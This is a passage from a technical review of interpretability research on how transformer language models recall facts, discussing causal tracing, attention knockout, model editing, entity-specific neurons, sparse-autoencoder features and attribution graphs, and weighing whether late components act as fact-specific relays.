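*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save its internal states.
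2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model still receives "is in downtown" but can't tell which building the prompt is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but replace the damaged state at one position and one layer with the saved clean one. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

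The indirect effect of a state $h$ is the answer's probability after restoring that state, minus its probability in the corrupted run:

$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{\text{restored } h}(\text{answer}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{answer}).$$

The total effect is the probability lost to corruption, calculated as the clean probability minus the corrupted one. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), noise on "The Space Needle" cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.4, that state's indirect effect would be 0.399, or about 43% of the total.

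Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at a single point, the last subject position at layer 15, raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points, almost half of what the noise had removed. This early site was the new discovery. There was also a late site, at the final position in the last layers, which was expected because the model makes its prediction there and restoring the very last state has to bring back the original answer.

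The residual stream is a running sum, so a large effect at layer 15 shows only that the information has arrived by then. To find out which components wrote it, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject position, restoring ten MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring ten attention layers recovered only 1.6. At the final position, attention mattered more and recovered about 8 points around layer 32. Retrieval at the subject is therefore spread over several layers, even for facts that the model knows. The dedicated relay account could still be right, because it concerns later components.

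A further experiment tested whether restoring a clean state at the early site depends on the MLPs there for its effect. The researchers restored the state but held the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention at its corrupted values produced no such difference. Apparently, the low-layer states identify the subject, and the MLPs in the middle layers turn that into information the model can use to produce the answer. Meng and colleagues proposed that attention in the higher layers then copies the result to the final position. They found similar traces in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion).

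### The limits of causal tracing

Restoring a clean state in a corrupted run shows whether that state is sufficient to bring the answer back. To test whether it is necessary, one puts a corrupted state into a clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the two tests can give very different results. A state may be sufficient but not necessary if, for example, another component can do the same job.

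The result also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment on 145 pairs of prompts, but instead of adding noise, they swapped the subject for a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. The clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping, depending on how many layers they restored at once. They suspect that noise produces internal states that never occur in normal use and so disrupts more than the model's knowledge of the subject, though their evidence for this comes from a different task.

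Noise also removes general information that a swap preserves. When the Colosseum is swapped in, the prompt still names a famous European landmark, so the restored state only has to supply the right city. With noise, it also has to supply the fact that the subject is a landmark. Some of the early-site effect under noise could therefore come from general cues. These cues can't explain the whole difference between the two methods, because a cue that favours cities in general would raise the logits of both "Paris" and "Rome", and the gap remained when Zhang and Nanda measured the difference between those logits.

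They also found that restoring several MLP layers together gives a sharper peak than restoring each layer alone and adding up the effects. The sharpness of a peak in a causal trace therefore depends partly on how many layers are restored together, and two studies that restore different numbers of layers can disagree about how concentrated recall is in the same model.

Raw probabilities also distort comparisons between frequent and rare facts. Suppose a frequent fact has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, and restoring the early site raises the corrupted probability to 0.35, an indirect effect of 0.25. A rare fact has probabilities of 0.06 and 0.01, and the same restoration raises the corrupted probability to 0.035, an indirect effect of 0.025. The early site looks ten times as important for the frequent fact, but in both cases restoring it recovers half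 of the probability that the noise removed. For a fair comparison, researchers have to report effects relative to the total effect, or in logits.

Meng and colleagues also tried to confirm the location of facts by editing them. They treated the output matrix $W$ of one middle-layer MLP as a linear associative memory, with the neuron activations at the last subject position as the key $k$. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they searched for an MLP output $v$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and replaced $W$ with

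$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}.$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. The matrix $C$ describes the keys that occur in ordinary text and shapes the change so that it alters other memories as little as possible. On a benchmark of 10,000 edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

This is weaker evidence about storage than it looks. The method optimises $v$ until the model produces the new answer, and a strong enough signal at a point that later attention reads should produce that answer whether or not the MLP held the original fact. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) notes, citing *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, that edits at other places can succeed too. The edits do confirm that the model uses what an MLP writes at the last subject position.

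### Attention knockout

Causal tracing finds states that contain useful information, but not the path the information takes from there. Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout to find that path.

A head computes its attention weights $a_{ij}$ from scores $s_{ij}$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + M_{ij})}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{ik} + M_{ik})}.$$

The mask $M_{ij}$ is normally zero for earlier positions and $-\infty$ for later ones. To block attention from the final position to the subject, the researchers also set $M_{ij} = -\infty$ where $i$ is the final position and $j$ is a subject position, in every head of the chosen layers. Since $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, the blocked weights become zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to 1. Suppose a head at the last word of "Miles Davis plays the" gives weights of 0.5 to "Davis", 0.3 to "plays" and 0.2 to "the". Knocking out "Davis"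 changes these weights to 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

The team applied this to GPT-2 XL, with 1,209 prompts, and GPT-J, with 1,199. They blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, which has only 28 layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt in earlier layers cut it by 35–45%. So the final position receives the relation first and the subject later.

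These are relative losses of probability, not of accuracy. A 60% loss lowers a probability of 0.5 to 0.2, which may still be the highest of any token. Part of the loss also occurs because many prompts begin with the subject, and GPT-style models depend heavily on a prompt's first token, whatever it is. When the researchers left attention to the first token intact, blocking the subject lowered the probability by at most about 40%.

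The last token of the subject matters most. GPT-2 XL usually kept its prediction when the final position could attend to that token but not to the rest of the subject. When it could attend to an earlier part of the subject but not to the last token, the probability of the prediction typically fell by 50–100%.

Knockout can miss an indirect path. Information about Miles Davis could move to "plays" in an early layer and reach the final position from there, without using any blocked connection. Blocking several layers at once reduces this leakage but doesn't rule it out. A large loss therefore shows that a direct connection matters, but the final position may still get information from the subject when the loss is small.

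### Enrichment, relation and extraction

Geva and colleagues combined the knockout results with other tests into an account of recall in three steps.

In the first step, the early and middle layers add related information to the subject's representation. The researchers applied the unembedding to the residual stream at the last subject position and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. For "Iron Man", GPT-2 XL's top tokens at layer 40 include "Marvel", "Avenger", "suit" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the 50 tokens also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with about 4% for the average of the name's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL. Removing the output of ten consecutive early MLPs cut the share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

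This measure doesn't separate knowledge of the subject from knowledge of its topic. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Enrichment seems to add both facts about the subject and more general information about the topic. If those facts are represented more weakly for a rare subject, later layers would receive mostly general information.

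The second step passes the relation to the final position. In GPT-2 XL this happens over several layers, since blocking it at a single layer made no significant difference. The words that express the relation need little processing beforehand. Giving later attention layers early representations of these words did much less damage than giving them early representations of the subject.

The third step extracts the requested attribute. In 68.2% of the prompts for GPT-2 XL and 76.7% for GPT-J, at least one attention layer's output at the final position promoted the model's eventual answer more than any other token. For MLP layers, the shares were 31.3% and 41%. On average, the answer ranked about 1,000th in the subject's representation before attention brought it to the top, so attention selects the attribute as well as moving it. The selection also depends on enrichment, because replacing the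 subject's representation with its version from an early layer reduced the extraction rate by up to half.

In almost a third of the GPT-2 XL prompts, no single attention layer ranked the answer first. In these cases, several layers may each have slightly raised the right token's score, as in the assembly account of rare facts, or an MLP may have extracted the answer. Geva and colleagues didn't sort their prompts by frequency, so it's unclear from their results whether rarer facts are concentrated in this group. When they blocked attention to the subject, the extraction rate was still 30.2%. Leakage could explain this, as could answers that are easy to guess from the rest of the prompt.

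The last two operations can also happen in the reverse order. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) studied prompts that ask for a country's capital and found two attention heads that pass the country's name to the final position. One of them also does part of the lookup, because its weights turn the bare embeddings of some countries into their capitals. To the extent that heads carry only the name, later layers have to retrieve the answer at the final position.

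### The choice of facts

Both original studies used facts from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset and kept only those that the model completed correctly. This filter suits the study of successful recall, but because of the frequency effect, it also removes most rare facts. The route these studies found is therefore mainly the one used for well-known facts.

The filter also lets through correct guesses. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) examines the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Of these, 510 (42%) contain a cue that could produce the answer without knowledge of the subject, such as a Swedish-sounding name when the answer is Sweden. In 365 (30%), the subject gets so few Wikipedia page views that the model is unlikely to have memorised the fact.

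The published averages therefore mix recall with guessing, probably in different proportions for frequent and rare facts. When Saynova and colleagues separated the cases, exact recall depended on MLPs in the middle layers, as in the earlier work, while guesses and answers from surface cues depended critically on late MLPs at the final position. If a study compares frequent and rare facts without removing the guesses, this difference between recall and guessing could look like an effect of frequency on recall.

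### LLaMA and Qwen models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated these experiments on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, the largest with 14 billion parameters. The team again used facts the models answered correctly, 100 in all. In most of the GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLPs at the last subject position had the largest effect. In the Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention at that position also had large effects. The team concludes that Qwen-based models store facts largely in early attention layers.

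The paper's own second experiment doesn't support this well. It restored a clean state at the last subject position, but held either attention or the MLPs at their corrupted values in the layers where the effects were most concentrated. The indirect effect fell in both cases.

| Model | Attention held corrupted | MLPs held corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
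| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test, the MLPs contribute most to recall in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. They prefer a third experiment, in which they remove the outputs of five consecutive layers at the last subject position and count how many of the model's top 50 tokens are related to the subject. In the Qwen-based models they show in detail, removing early attention outputs greatly reduced this count.

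A simpler explanation for that drop is that the MLPs at the last subject position did not receive the whole name. In "Space Needle", information about "Space" can reach that position only through attention. Without early attention, the MLPs there may have only "Needle" to work with and retrieve the wrong things or nothing, even if they store all the facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) had already found strong early attention effects in GPT-J. It attributes them to the model recognising a name made of several tokens, and its test of the paths through attention and MLPs suggested that attention is not an important mediator of the recall itself. The same could be true of Qwen. Choe and colleagues say the cause of the difference is unclear, and one of their hypotheses is about how the models split names into tokens.

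The results also vary within families. Early attention mattered in GPT-2 Large and, when the team removed module outputs, in LLaMA 3.2 3B. One DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. Retrieval at the subject looks fairly general, though there is some doubt about how attention and MLPs divide the work. These experiments don't show whether the later extraction step works the same way in all four families.

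### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models replace the MLP in each layer with a set of smaller MLPs, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs. Experts are natural units smaller than a layer, so researchers can test whether recall depends on one of them or on many.

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) studied two sparse mixture-of-experts models in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. For each token, Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, and Mixtral-8x7B uses 2 of 8 in each of its 32. For each model, they collected 256 CounterFact facts, using half to select a layer and an expert and the other half to test them. They corrupted the subject with noise, restored expert outputs at the final position only, and measured the logit of the right answer minus that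 of a fixed wrong one, such as "Virginia" against "Milan" for the location of Virginia State Route 33.

In Qwen3, restoring the expert outputs in layer 44 had the largest effect. It raised the right answer's lead by 0.90 logits, which multiplies its odds against the wrong answer by about 2.5. Expert 69 alone produced 0.46 logits of this, or 51.4% of the layer's effect, and the layer's other active experts contributed far less on average. Using the output saved from a different fact didn't help at all, so the content of the expert's output mattered too. But restoring the expert never made the right answer the model's first choice, so most of what the noise destroyed must lie elsewhere.

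In Mixtral, the selected layer was 19, and restoring it raised the lead by 0.46 logits. Layer 21 did slightly better in the test half, so the effect belongs to a band of middle layers. No single expert stood out. The selected expert recovered less than other active experts, but the two active experts together recovered more than other pairs from the same layer. The method can therefore find a partly concentrated effect in one model and a shared one in another. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's finer division into experts may allow narrower roles, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to establish the cause.

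Of the late components in these studies, Expert 69 comes closest to having a large share of the effect. It was active for 116 of the 128 test facts, so it isn't dedicated to any one of them. Its average effect was above 1 logit for countries, headquarters and places of work, 0.83 for citizenship and only 0.02 for musical and other genres. Each average comes from only five to nine facts, but together they suggest that the expert helps with places and nationalities in general. Some of its many neurons could still be dedicated to particular facts.

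The selection of facts again limits conclusions about frequency. The study included only facts for which the right answer scored clearly higher than the wrong one in the clean run and lost much of that lead under noise. It did not compare frequent with rare facts. It also restored outputs only at the final position, so it can't show how retrieval at the subject works in these models.

### The place of a late relay

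A late relay would sit at the final token position, after the subject's information arrives there and before the unembedding. In GPT-2 XL, this would be in the upper half of the network, since the heads whose weights link subjects to their attributes are mostly in layers 24 to 45. Any MLP neuron or feature that amplifies the answer would have to come after the head that delivers it.

The extracting heads only partly fit the definition of a relay, because they help select the answer as well as pass it on. They also do not appear to be dedicated, since seven heads in GPT-2 XL each extracted the answer for at least 10% of the prompts. Late neurons and features are more plausible candidates for dedicated components.

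Causal tracing alone can't identify a relay, because any component that carries the answer late at the final position will restore the answer, whether it retrieved it, passed it on or added it up from many small cues. One way to tell these cases apart is to check whether the answer is already in the residual stream just before the component acts. A relay requires this, but a late MLP that retrieves the answer from the subject's name does not. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject should also deactivate a relay, apart from leakage, while features for the relation or the answer type should stay active.

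An experimenter can strengthen the signal for a rare fact either at the last subject position, before extraction, or at the final position, just after extraction. If only strengthening it at the final position makes the late components respond as they do for a frequent fact, the relay is available but the signal is lost during extraction.

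## Components that carry a particular fact or answer

Some neurons respond to a single person or place, and some late components make a particular answer more likely. If the model recalls facts through dedicated relays, one component must do both. In the experiments so far, the components that respond to a single entity are mostly in the early layers, while most late components act on a relation or an answer that many facts share.

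### Entity cells

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven models for MLP neurons that are each tied to a single entity. They call these entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

They chose 200 popular entities from PopQA, including Barack Obama, Paris and *Star Wars*, and put each into prompts about different attributes, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For every MLP neuron, they recorded the activation at the last token of the name. They then subtracted the neuron's average over 399 generic prompts and divided by its standard deviation over those prompts, which gives a standardised activation $z$. Each neuron's score for the entity is

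$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z},$$

and the neuron with the highest score in any layer is the entity's candidate cell.

Suppose one neuron has standardised activations of 9 and 11 on two prompts about Trump. The mean is 10, the standard deviation is 1, and the score is 100. A neuron with activations of 5 and 15 has the same mean but scores only 20. The formula favours neurons that respond strongly and consistently across prompts. However, a weak neuron with activations of 3.00 and 3.01 would score about 1,800. The study used only two prompts per entity, and some of the roughly half a million neurons are likely to have such close activations by chance, so a high score is weak evidence until an intervention confirms it.

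In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest results, 198 of the 200 candidates were in the first six of its 28 layers. The other two belonged to *Power* and *Saw*, titles that are also ordinary English words.

The researchers tested each candidate neuron by multiplying its activation by factors from 1 down to −3. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, on a scale anchored to the model's answers about unfamiliar names. Recall of facts about Trump barely changed, at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 caused a substantial loss for their own entity without destabilising the model. Multiplying by −3 is harsher than removing the neuron, because it triples the neuron's output and reverses its sign. Recall might fall much less if the output were set to zero.

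The second test worked in the opposite direction. The researchers replaced the name with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave the placeholder the average representation of all the entities, and then activated one cell. They used the 109 questions that the model could answer from the real name, and counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely. The model answered 63.3% correctly with the matching cell, and 1.8% with another entity's cell or the average representation alone. The researchers chose the best of nine strengths for each entity, which inflates the result, but hardly enough to explain so large a gap.

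These cells are dedicated to an entity, since one cell gives access to several facts about it. They act before the model has retrieved any answer, so they are not relays. Yona and colleagues describe them as access points to an entity's identity. Tests with different spellings support this, since the names for Paris in several scripts led to the same neuron, and "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron.

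Some entities in the published list share a cell, though. Examples are Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured the activation at that word. The scoring formula doesn't account for whether a neuron also responds to other entities, so some cells may represent the last word of a name and its associations.

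The results were much weaker in other model families, as Yona and colleagues report.

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Of these, cells that also passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo, suppressing a cell also damaged recall for the control entity. Either these models spread an entity's identity over more neurons, or the method is poor at finding their cells. Either way, single-neuron access to an entity is too uncommon outside the Qwen family to explain reliable recall in general.

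### Familiar names and athletes' sports

Other features respond to whether the model knows an entity at all. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for these features in Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders, using basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they excluded the rest.

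They scored each feature by how often it was active on known entities minus how often it was active on unknown ones. A feature active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown names would score 0.8. In the 2-billion-parameter model, features separated known from unknown entities best from around layer 9 onwards. To find the most general feature, they compared each feature's lowest score across the four entity types and picked the feature with the highest one. It was active for LeBron James, San Francisco, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". A second feature was active for unrecognised names, such as "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine".

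The known-entity feature responds to both a basketball player and a Beatles song, so it is far from dedicated to a particular fact. It may still help explain why recall differs between familiar and unfamiliar names, because it affects the heads that extract answers. Two of these heads, in layers 18 and 20, attended more to familiar names. Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening the known-entity feature increased attention to the name, and that strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced it even for familiar names.

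This is what we would expect under the shared-mechanism account, in which the same heads handle all the names but draw less information from the unfamiliar ones. However, the interventions were strong. In related experiments on refusals, the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector. It is therefore unclear how much of the natural difference in attention comes from these features.

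These heads belong to a circuit that Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) had described in *Fact Finding*, a study of how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. As usual, early MLPs look up the sport at the end of the athlete's name, and attention later moves it to the final position. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar circuit in two sizes of Gemma 2.

The early part of this circuit has to distinguish one athlete from another, because the rest of the prompt doesn't identify the athlete. The later part doesn't have to, and in Gemma 2 2B its extraction heads aren't dedicated to any one entity, since the same heads matter for players, films, cities and songs.

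### Late heads and late MLPs

*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of attention heads in the later layers. Mover heads attend from the final position to the subject and transfer information about it. Relation heads attend to the words that express the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers. A mover head can act as a relay, but neither kind has to be dedicated to a particular fact.

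Late MLPs are a more promising place to look for fact-specific components. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, studied them by fine-tuning four models on new facts. Their method then uses the fine-tuned weights for chosen components at chosen token positions as a model processes a prompt, and the original weights everywhere else. This preserves what earlier layers have computed, which restoring a saved state would overwrite, so it helps distinguish a component that retrieves a fact from one that only passes it on.

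Most of the new facts were about actors who star together in invented films. Each dataset contained 1,000 records, with ten templated examples per record. The model had to complete a sentence with the second actor's name, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the model's five most likely predictions.

Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the final position nearly restored the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere else gave accuracy close to zero. Sometimes one of the two positions was enough. At the name, the fine-tuned weights add the fact to the actor's representation, which matches the usual route. At the final position, they can retrieve the fact even though the weights that processed the actor's name were never trained on it. Retrieval at the final position was much stronger in Gemma 1.1 and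 Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

The researchers then traced most of the second pathway's effect in Gemma and Llama 3 to the MLPs and the attention heads' output matrices in the last quarter of the layers. Without the output matrices, accuracy fell by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama 3. The weights that determine where a head attends could come from a model that had learned the same kind of sentence about different people. When the researchers used attention weights from such a model, and fact-specific output matrices and MLPs only at the final position, Gemma reached 63% and Llama 3 reached 34%.

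The late layers can therefore hold information about particular facts, which supports part of the dedicated account. But in this pathway they look up the answer rather than relay it, since no earlier component has recovered it. The experiments can't show whether each fact depends on only a few neurons, because Nief and colleagues swapped whole weight matrices that store all 1,000 facts together. Removing a small group of late neurons to disrupt one fact, then testing recall of the other 999, would answer that question.

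### Separate components for countries and relations

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped sparse-autoencoder features that tend to be active together in Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model about the capital, currency and language of ten countries and recorded the strongest features at every layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9. After they removed features active on more than 1% of ordinary text, the remaining links formed separate clusters, some for countries and some for relations.

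When the researchers removed the China cluster from a prompt about China's capital, the model's most likely answer changed from "Beijing" to "Madrid", followed by "Warsaw" and "Rome". It still predicted capitals, but not China's. When they removed the capital-city cluster instead, the top predictions included "the" and "China", so the model had retained the country but not the "capital of" relation.

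Replacing one country's cluster with another's made the model answer for the new country 96% of the time. For example, the model answered "English" to a question about China's language when Deng and colleagues suppressed the China cluster and amplified the Nigeria cluster. Replacing the relation worked 93% of the time, and replacing both worked 90% of the time. When they used only the most important feature of each cluster, these rates fell to 83%, 83% and 75%. Removing a country's cluster left accuracy on questions about other countries at about 100%, so the country clusters are fairly specific to their countries.

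Eight of the ten country clusters started in the first layer. The relation clusters were mostly in the last quarter to half of the network and were used for all ten countries. This suggests that the model combines a country and a relation to produce an answer. If so, it would not need a separate late component for the fact that Beijing is China's capital, at least for these questions.

Some country clusters extended into the late layers. The China cluster ran through almost the whole network, while the Nigeria cluster was concentrated in the early and middle layers. China is probably mentioned more often in the training text, but two countries are too few to show that frequency explains the difference. The word clusters from the same study also don't fit that explanation well. The cluster for "love" spanned nearly every layer, while the one for "red", also a common word, did not.

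The late part of the China cluster may not be a relay either. The method links features by their activity across the whole prompt, so this part could be active at the word "China" rather than at the final position, where a relay has to act. A long chain of features may also be a single unchanged signal, as with layer-by-layer transcoders.

### How attribution graphs work

An attribution graph shows how features contribute to a single prediction. To build one, researchers replace the model's MLPs with a transcoder, usually a cross-layer one, and hold the attention weights at their values from the original run. This makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so an edge in the graph can represent it with a single number. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate answers and error terms for what the transcoder doesn't reproduce.

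Features can affect an answer through intermediate features, so researchers add up all the paths. If $A_{ij}$ is the share of node $i$'s input that comes from node $j$, the influence of feature $n$ on an answer's logit is

$$I_n = \left[A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots\right]_{\text{logit},\,n}.$$

The first term counts direct paths, the second counts paths with one feature in between, and so on. Suppose a "Texas" feature supplies half the input to an "Austin" feature, which supplies 40% of the input to the logit for "Austin". The Texas feature also supplies 10% of that logit's input directly, so its total influence on the logit is $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3$.

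Fixing the attention weights makes this calculation possible. However, the graph can then show only what a head carried from the subject, not why the head attended to it. If a model fails to recall rare facts because its extraction heads attend too little to unfamiliar names, a standard attribution graph would show the result but not the cause.

The graphs are also large. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) states that the graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma 2 2B usually has 600 to 5,000 features, and cites an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read one graph.

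### Features that promote an answer

To speed this up, Birardi and Paulo test each feature on a few short prompts about related concepts and sort the features by where they are most active. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" gets the label "Texas". Others peak on small words such as "is" and "the" just before a particular word, and get labels such as "Say (Austin)". One feature in layer 20 looked like a detector for "is" on the original prompt, but on the test prompts it was active on "is", "the" and "as" whenever the next content word was "capital".

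For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", this procedure placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". The groups suggest a sequence from city to state to capital, followed by features that promote the answer. The "Say" features are good candidates for relays, but their position in the network is partly determined by the sorting rules, which allow the "Say" label only from layer 7 onwards.

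The researchers tested whether the labels describe what the features do by trying to swap one answer for another. They built a graph for a city in each of the 50 states, which gives 2,450 ordered pairs of different states. For each pair, they suppressed features from the first state's graph and amplified the corresponding features from the second. The model then gave the second state's capital in 72.8% of cases. When they used random sets with the same number of features in the same layers, the swap succeeded in 0.7% of cases.

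This experiment was the largest part of a collection of 44,596 interventions in four domains. Swaps succeeded for 77.8% of pairs when the answer was a book's author and 41.7% when it was a company's founder, but only 18.9% when it was a painter's first name. Random features did much worse in every domain, so the labels clearly identify features with the right kind of effect.

The 72.8% is much weaker evidence for late relays. The researchers could change the features for the city, the state, the capital or any combination of these, which gives seven versions of each swap. They also varied the strength when a swap failed, and they counted a pair as successful if any version worked. They ran a similar search with the random sets, so the comparison is fair, but the result doesn't isolate the features that promote the answer. Changing "Dallas" to another city early on would alter everything downstream,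 whether or not the model uses a relay.

Even if a "Say (Austin)" feature does pass the answer to the output, it could do the same for every fact whose answer is Austin, such as the location of the University of Texas's main campus. It would then be a relay dedicated to an answer word rather than to a single fact. Researchers can't test this with state capitals alone, because each capital is the answer for only one state. They would have to suppress the feature and ask the model several different questions whose answer is "Austin". If the model fails on all of them but still answers correctly that the capital of Ohio is Columbus, the feature is dedicated to the answer word.

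If relays belong to answers, a model can recall that an obscure sculptor was born in Paris with the same "Paris" features it uses for the Eiffel Tower. A relay would then be missing mainly for rare answers, however well known the subject. An experiment that compares only frequent and rare facts would mix the effect of a rare fact with that of a rare answer, especially if the rare facts tend to have rarer answers. To separate the two, it would need rare facts with common answers and frequent facts with uncommon ones.

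### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

The features behind "Paris" show this kind of sharing. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited Gemma 2 2B so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then compared the attribution graphs from before and after the edit. They used MEMIT, which changes the MLP weights in several layers, here layers 3 to 10. Features that disappeared after the edit may help produce "Paris", and features that appeared may help produce "Rome".

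The features that disappeared were concentrated at the final position in layers 15 to 25, with others at the relation words "in the". New features appeared in layers 7 to 10 at the last token of the Eiffel Tower's name, where the edit takes effect, and in late layers at the final position.

The edit left the weights of those late layers unchanged, so their features must have changed because different information reached them, which is how a relay should behave. The model already had the late "Rome" features for other purposes and reused them for the false fact about the Eiffel Tower. But this edit, like Meng and colleagues' edits to GPT-2 XL, may have forced an unusually strong signal through the network.

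The old features weren't dedicated to the Eiffel Tower either. The top-ranked one, in layer 18, promotes French words and is active on text such as "Grand Palais at Paris". It appeared in four of the 25 edits Friedman and Song examined, and all four involved facts about France. Another responds to "Louvre Museum in Paris". Removing these features should affect many facts about France, though the researchers didn't test this.

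Several of the other features were related to the place much more broadly. Those that disappeared included features for the French Revolution and French ports, while the new ones included features for Roman mythology and the papacy. The location of the Eiffel Tower is very well known, yet the late layers seem to represent its answer together with general associations. If those associations contribute to the prediction, even this fact partly fits the assembly account.

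The researchers tested the causal effect of such features in up to 24 edits by activating them in the unedited model. Activating the top-ranked 5% of the new features together raised the new answer's logit by 9.98 relative to the average token, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by overall influence. The two methods were about equally good at suppressing the old answer. Single features rarely had much effect, so a late relay, where one exists, probably consists of several features.

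The comparison is weaker because the transcoder was trained on the model before the edit. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, a standard measure of how much of the input's influence on the answer passes through the transcoder's features was only 0.49 after the edit. Much of the new computation was therefore in the error terms, which have no interpretation. Sparse dictionaries also have more general problems that could affect all of these feature-level results.

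### Rare names and answers

None of these studies was designed to compare rare facts with frequent ones. Yona and colleagues selected entities for their popularity, Deng and colleagues used ten countries whose facts the model always got right, and Friedman and Song didn't sort their edits by frequency, so their results can't show that rare facts lack the components they found.

Frequency probably matters for entity cells, because there are too few neurons for every entity to have its own. The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B have about 19,000 neurons each, or about 114,000 in total, while English Wikipedia alone has articles about millions of subjects. If single-neuron cells are common among famous entities, most obscure ones must rely on combinations of shared neurons. Running the same search on PopQA's least popular subjects would test this with little compute, although the suppression test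 works only when the model can recall something about the subject.

The state-capital swaps included some less prominent answers. Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska worked as starting points but barely as targets. Birardi and Paulo suggest that this is because the model gives these capitals a low probability and often doesn't rank them first even without an intervention. That explanation is simpler than supposing that the model has no strong answer features for Carson City or Montpelier, but a missing relay and a poorly learned fact would produce the same result in these swaps.

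The unknown entities in the study by Ferrando and colleagues include obscure and invented names, and the model failed on every attribute tested for them, so the study compares successful recall with failure. The assembly account is meant to explain rare facts that the model recalls correctly. In this study, such a fact would either count towards a known entity or fall into the group that the researchers left out.

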